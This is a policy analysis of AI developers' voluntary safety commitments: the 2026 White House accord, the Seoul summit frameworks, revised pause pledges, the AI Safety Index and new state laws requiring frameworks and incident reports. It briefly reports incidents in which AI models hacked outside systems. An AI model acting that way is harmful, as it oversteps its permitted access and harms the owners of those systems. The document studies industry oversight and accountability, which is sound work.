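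Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball points out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. The text says that turning the steps into law may make sense over time, and that the companies will carry them out regardless.

The signatories and their allies described the accord quite differently. Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said much the same. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, saw it as an attempt to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. Londono (2026),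 in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, considered it in many ways a positive step that left other governance questions unanswered.

Critics doubted that companies would police themselves. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, pointed to recent incidents in which AI models had hacked outside systems, and warned that the consequences would grow as models improved. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

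Both sides could cite reports about OpenAI from that week. The day before the signing, the company halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord's second layer is meant to catch such failures, but it can work only if executives listen to the team.

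The companies benefited from the accord immediately. Basu describes it as making industry self-regulation Washington's response to a series of alarming safety failures. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. But Rugaber and colleagues note that companies were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had previously promised to. So the companies were partly getting credit for earlier promises. That is a reason to watch what they do next, but it isn't yet evidence of safety-washing, because they had not had time to keep or break their new promises.

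The accord originally had no deadlines. The White House published some after the companies met the government's AI task force in early December, though the promises remain voluntary (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

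### Is the new accord better written than the old one?

Because of the weaknesses in the 2023 text, Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, target the right companies, and be verifiable by the public. These three recommendations can also be used to judge the 2026 accord.

The accord is more precise than its predecessor in some respects. It sets a deadline of 31 December for hiring an auditor, which is easier to verify than whether a company "advances privacy", as the 2023 text asked. The auditor's task is much less clear. The controls have to be "robust" and work "as intended", but each company decides what it intended. The accord also sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so a company could meet the hiring deadline and not receive its first report until 2029.

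The 2026 commitments are also better targeted, if only because fewer companies signed them. In 2023 the White House asked companies to protect their model weights, though most of them did not develop models. Five of the six signatories in 2026 are known in AI mainly for developing frontier models. The sixth, Nvidia, mainly sells chips but also makes models. All six still accepted the same four duties. Wang and colleagues prefer the approach of a separate 2024 White House agreement on sexual abuse images, which gave Meta and Microsoft different duties because they run different platforms.

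The accord does worst on public verification. The auditors and internal teams report to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish what they find. Yet the text promises that the arrangement will give customers and the public confidence in the technology. The public will be able to see whether a company has announced a timetable and named an auditor, but will have to take the company's word on whether the controls work. Wang and colleagues suggested that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, saying what they had done about each part. For the 2026 accord, that report would be due in late March 2027.

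*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) says that in October the task force told AI companies to report incidents to the government. These reports may help the government supervise the companies, but they don't help the public check on the companies unless the government publishes them.

### Evaluators and investigators

Two of the signatories have given outsiders access under separate arrangements. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like an employee's. The company compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

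OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within a scope it has agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

These arrangements could fill much of the gap that Wang and colleagues found, since an evaluator inside the company can see whether it is keeping a promise that nobody has documented. Their value depends on how the companies use their remaining powers. Redacting a security detail does the public little harm, but redacting a failed test would defeat the purpose, and readers of the published report may not be able to tell which was removed. The comparison with bank examiners is also limited, because they answer to a regulator with legal powers, while METR was invited in by the company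 it examines.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, does have legal powers. After the September meeting, Trump did not include it in his list of agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, an omission Duball calls notable. The FTC had opened an investigation that summer. CBS News reported in October that the agency had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, and had reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

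The FTC is relying on its existing power over unfair or deceptive business practices, so a company that misleads its customers about keeping a voluntary commitment could break the law. The subpoenas are not a finding that either company did so. Investigators can use them to get internal documents and testimony, which Wang and colleagues could not obtain because they worked from public documents.

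## Did companies keep the promises they made at the Seoul summit?

The promise companies made in Seoul is easier to check than most of their promises to the White House, because it called for a specific document by a set date. In May 2024 sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Mistral in France, Zhipu in China, and Naver and Samsung in South Korea. Each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

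The full text appears in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless reduced, explain how it chose them, give examples, and describe what it would do if a model reached one. The companies also made a pause pledge. In the extreme, they "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risks below the thresholds.

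Two clauses soften the promise. The companies' approaches "may evolve", as long as they publish the changes and the reasons for them. They may also withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal more commercial secrets than the benefit to society justifies.

### Who published a framework?

Two outside projects that track whether companies keep such promises reached quite different results. The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, compared each company's framework with every part of the Seoul text. Its Seoul Commitment Tracker grades the policies as written, and their implementation where there is evidence. Nine days after the deadline, the Midas Project (2025) announced that ten of the sixteen companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled all the components. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. It found vague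 risk thresholds at all the companies, but credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing biological weapons, cyberattacks and deceptive models.

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, records whether a company has published a framework but does not grade it. Four companies joined the original sixteen signatories after the summit, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies (December 2025 Update)* (2025) counts twelve published frameworks, ten of them from the original sixteen. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six signatories had published nothing: Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute from the original group, and 01.AI and MiniMax from the later one. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

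The Midas Project judged in February 2025 that ten of the sixteen companies had not done everything they promised. By another count, ten of the sixteen now have a published framework. Meta and xAI are in both groups.

The companies with no framework are the clearest case of a broken promise, because they promised to publish one. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. Their best defence is that the commitments cover only frontier AI, which the text defines as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A phone maker like Samsung could plausibly say that it has no such model. The defence is less plausible for Mistral and Z.ai, which signed the commitments and whose main business is selling general-purpose models.

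The twelve published frameworks scored low when Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed them on 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Part of the problem was vague wording, which makes it hard to tell whether a company has done what it said.

OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. But its thresholds mostly describe what a model might help someone do, with no clear link to particular test results. Meta's framework sets benchmark thresholds for cyberattacks but discloses none for chemical and biological weapons. Under the Seoul commitments, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but an outsider could not do that with either company's rules on biological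 weapons.

### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

A dispute over Google shows how much the Seoul text leaves open. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, calling it experimental. It had not yet published a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and limitations. It published a short card in April and a fuller report later that month. In August, Time magazine reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them and that its models go through rigorous safety checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute.

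The lawmakers' complaint was fair, but it's hard to prove a breach from the text of the commitments. Companies promised "public transparency" about their risk assessments but set no deadline for reporting on each model. They also promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in those assessments. Google may well have tested the model in time and reported late, in which case it kept its promise to test but didn't disclose the results at the time. The delay still mattered because people were using the model before they could judge its risks.

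### What happened to the pause pledges

Anthropic's pledge is the best documented. In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, the company wrote that "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet its own safety requirements. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called this commitment perhaps the "most notable aspect" of the company's policy. The pledge remained through several revisions, and the summary of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

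Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 24 February 2026, ended the unconditional pledge. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

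Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as AI.

- Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead.
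- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. It will then match their level of risk reduction, and delay until it can.

Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in any other situation. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) quotes Sabina Nong, who led the evidence-gathering for the AI Safety Index, as saying that Anthropic would now consider pausing only if its competitors did the same. Her summary overlooks the first situation, in which competitors don't need to do anything. But several companies are building comparable models, so Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence of such a lead, and Nong may turn out to be right in practice.

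Anthropic (2026) explained the change in a post published the same day. The company had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive. Governments had moved slowly, and the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. A report by the research organisation RAND describes its highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

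The last reason is an odd defence of dropping a pause pledge, because the pledge was to pause if the company could not build the safeguards. Anthropic also writes that it recognised from the start that some later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible to achieve alone. A more relevant argument in the policy is that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. This argument is serious, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023 too. Anthropic adds that the situation has not yet arisen.

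Google DeepMind made a similar argument a year earlier. In its February 2025 framework, published just before the Seoul deadline, the company warned that its adoption of the measures "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It argued that some measures do society much less good unless all the relevant developers adopt them. So Google's plan for meeting the Seoul promise included an exception that the promise did not contain.

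The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, reviewed the pledges of all four leading American developers. According to its *AI Safety Index* (2026), Google DeepMind has since "effectively voided" the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. OpenAI's second Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors. One reviewer judged that Meta, which published a new framework in April 2026, has also backslid. Even in its first framework, Meta promised protection against theft at the highest level of risk only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

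These companies have not all backed away from their pledges to the same degree. The institute's own grading sheets still list a halt to development among OpenAI's safeguards at the "Critical" level, so OpenAI's pledge looks weakened but not abandoned. Nong told Krishan that Google DeepMind and Meta had voided their commitments entirely, which is a stronger claim about Meta than the one in the index.

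### Is an open revision safety-washing?

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Krishan that the companies had "all broken promises now". For Anthropic at least, "revised" is the more accurate word. The company changed its rules before reaching the levels at which it expected them to become unworkable, announced the change and published its reasons.

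The Seoul text seems to allow this, because its clause on evolving approaches covers all eight numbered paragraphs of the commitments, including the one that contains the pause pledge. A critic can reply that refusing to build an intolerably dangerous model was the substance of the promise, not just an approach to it. If the companies' only fixed duty were to explain themselves, the governments that announced the commitments would have gained little.

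A better test is whether a company still claims credit for a promise after changing it. Anthropic drew attention to its pause pledge in 2023, while governments were deciding how to treat AI developers. It would be safety-washing if the company, or anyone on its behalf, still cited that pledge as a reason to trust it or to postpone a law. Replacing the pledge in public isn't safety-washing, but it is a reason to rely less on the company's next pledge.

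Smaller changes to commitments are easier to miss. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats those safeguards had to stop. Anthropic listed both changes and its reasons in the policy's changelog, but few customers or lawmakers read changelogs.

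### The AI Safety Index

The July 2026 edition of the index graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts gave each company a letter grade in the areas assigned to them. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the areas to get an overall grade. The table shows the companies' overall grades, their grades for existential safety (preparation for extreme risks from future AI), and the index's entries on the Seoul commitments.

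| Company | Overall | Existential safety | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ | Framework published and substantially implemented |
| OpenAI | C | D+ | Framework published, implementation in progress |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | Framework published, implementation in progress |
| Meta | D+ | F | Framework published and substantially implemented |
| Z.ai | D- | F | Signed, no framework |
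| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | Not signed |
| xAI | F | F | Framework published, implementation in progress |
| DeepSeek | F | F | Not signed |
| Mistral | F | F | Signed, no framework |

Signing the Seoul commitments was a poor predictor of a company's overall grade. Alibaba Cloud never signed and still finished ahead of two companies that did. Anthropic's Seoul entry comes from its own answer to the institute's survey, and concerns how much of its current framework it has put into practice. A company can therefore remove a pause pledge from its framework and still report that it has substantially implemented what remains. The reviewers separately criticised Anthropic for removing its pledge, and one wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

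One reviewer's comments also prompted the institute to raise the charge of safety-washing by name. The charge is that companies promote their products as safer than the alternatives when they differ only marginally on the largest risks. The best grade for existential safety is a D+, which is consistent with that charge.

There are good reasons not to treat the grades as measurements. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe, which measures agreement with a policy as much as it measures safety. Reviewers also chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute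 keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much they disagreed.

Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the survey, so they lost the chance to describe unpublished practices. Answering the survey is also one of the indicators. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume companies' official reports are true.

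Mistral objects that the method penalises open models. It told Axios that customers decide how to adapt its models and can add the safety controls they need, and that outside scrutiny of open models is a check on a handful of powerful companies. The objection is partly fair for the indicator on whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards, which is much harder once anyone can download the model. But it doesn't explain why Mistral has not published a safety framework, and keeping models closed doesn't guarantee a good grade, since xAI got an F.

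Four of the nine indicators for current harms are safety benchmarks or collections of them. Where scores on such a benchmark correlate strongly with model capabilities, a company may earn a better grade partly by building a more capable model. The reviewers warned that benchmark scores understate real risk, and they also considered lawsuits and reported incidents.

### From promise to legal duty

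Three American states have turned part of the Seoul promise into law. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. All three require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The laws define a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

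California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

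SB 53 also addresses two problems that the voluntary system left critics to police. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Large developers also must not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

These duties mainly concern publishing, reporting and auditing, and companies still largely decide for themselves whether to pause. The duties also may not apply to the documents in which companies made their best-known promises. Anthropic addresses the state laws in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which mainly covers models it has released to customers. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained the original pause pledge, remains voluntary.
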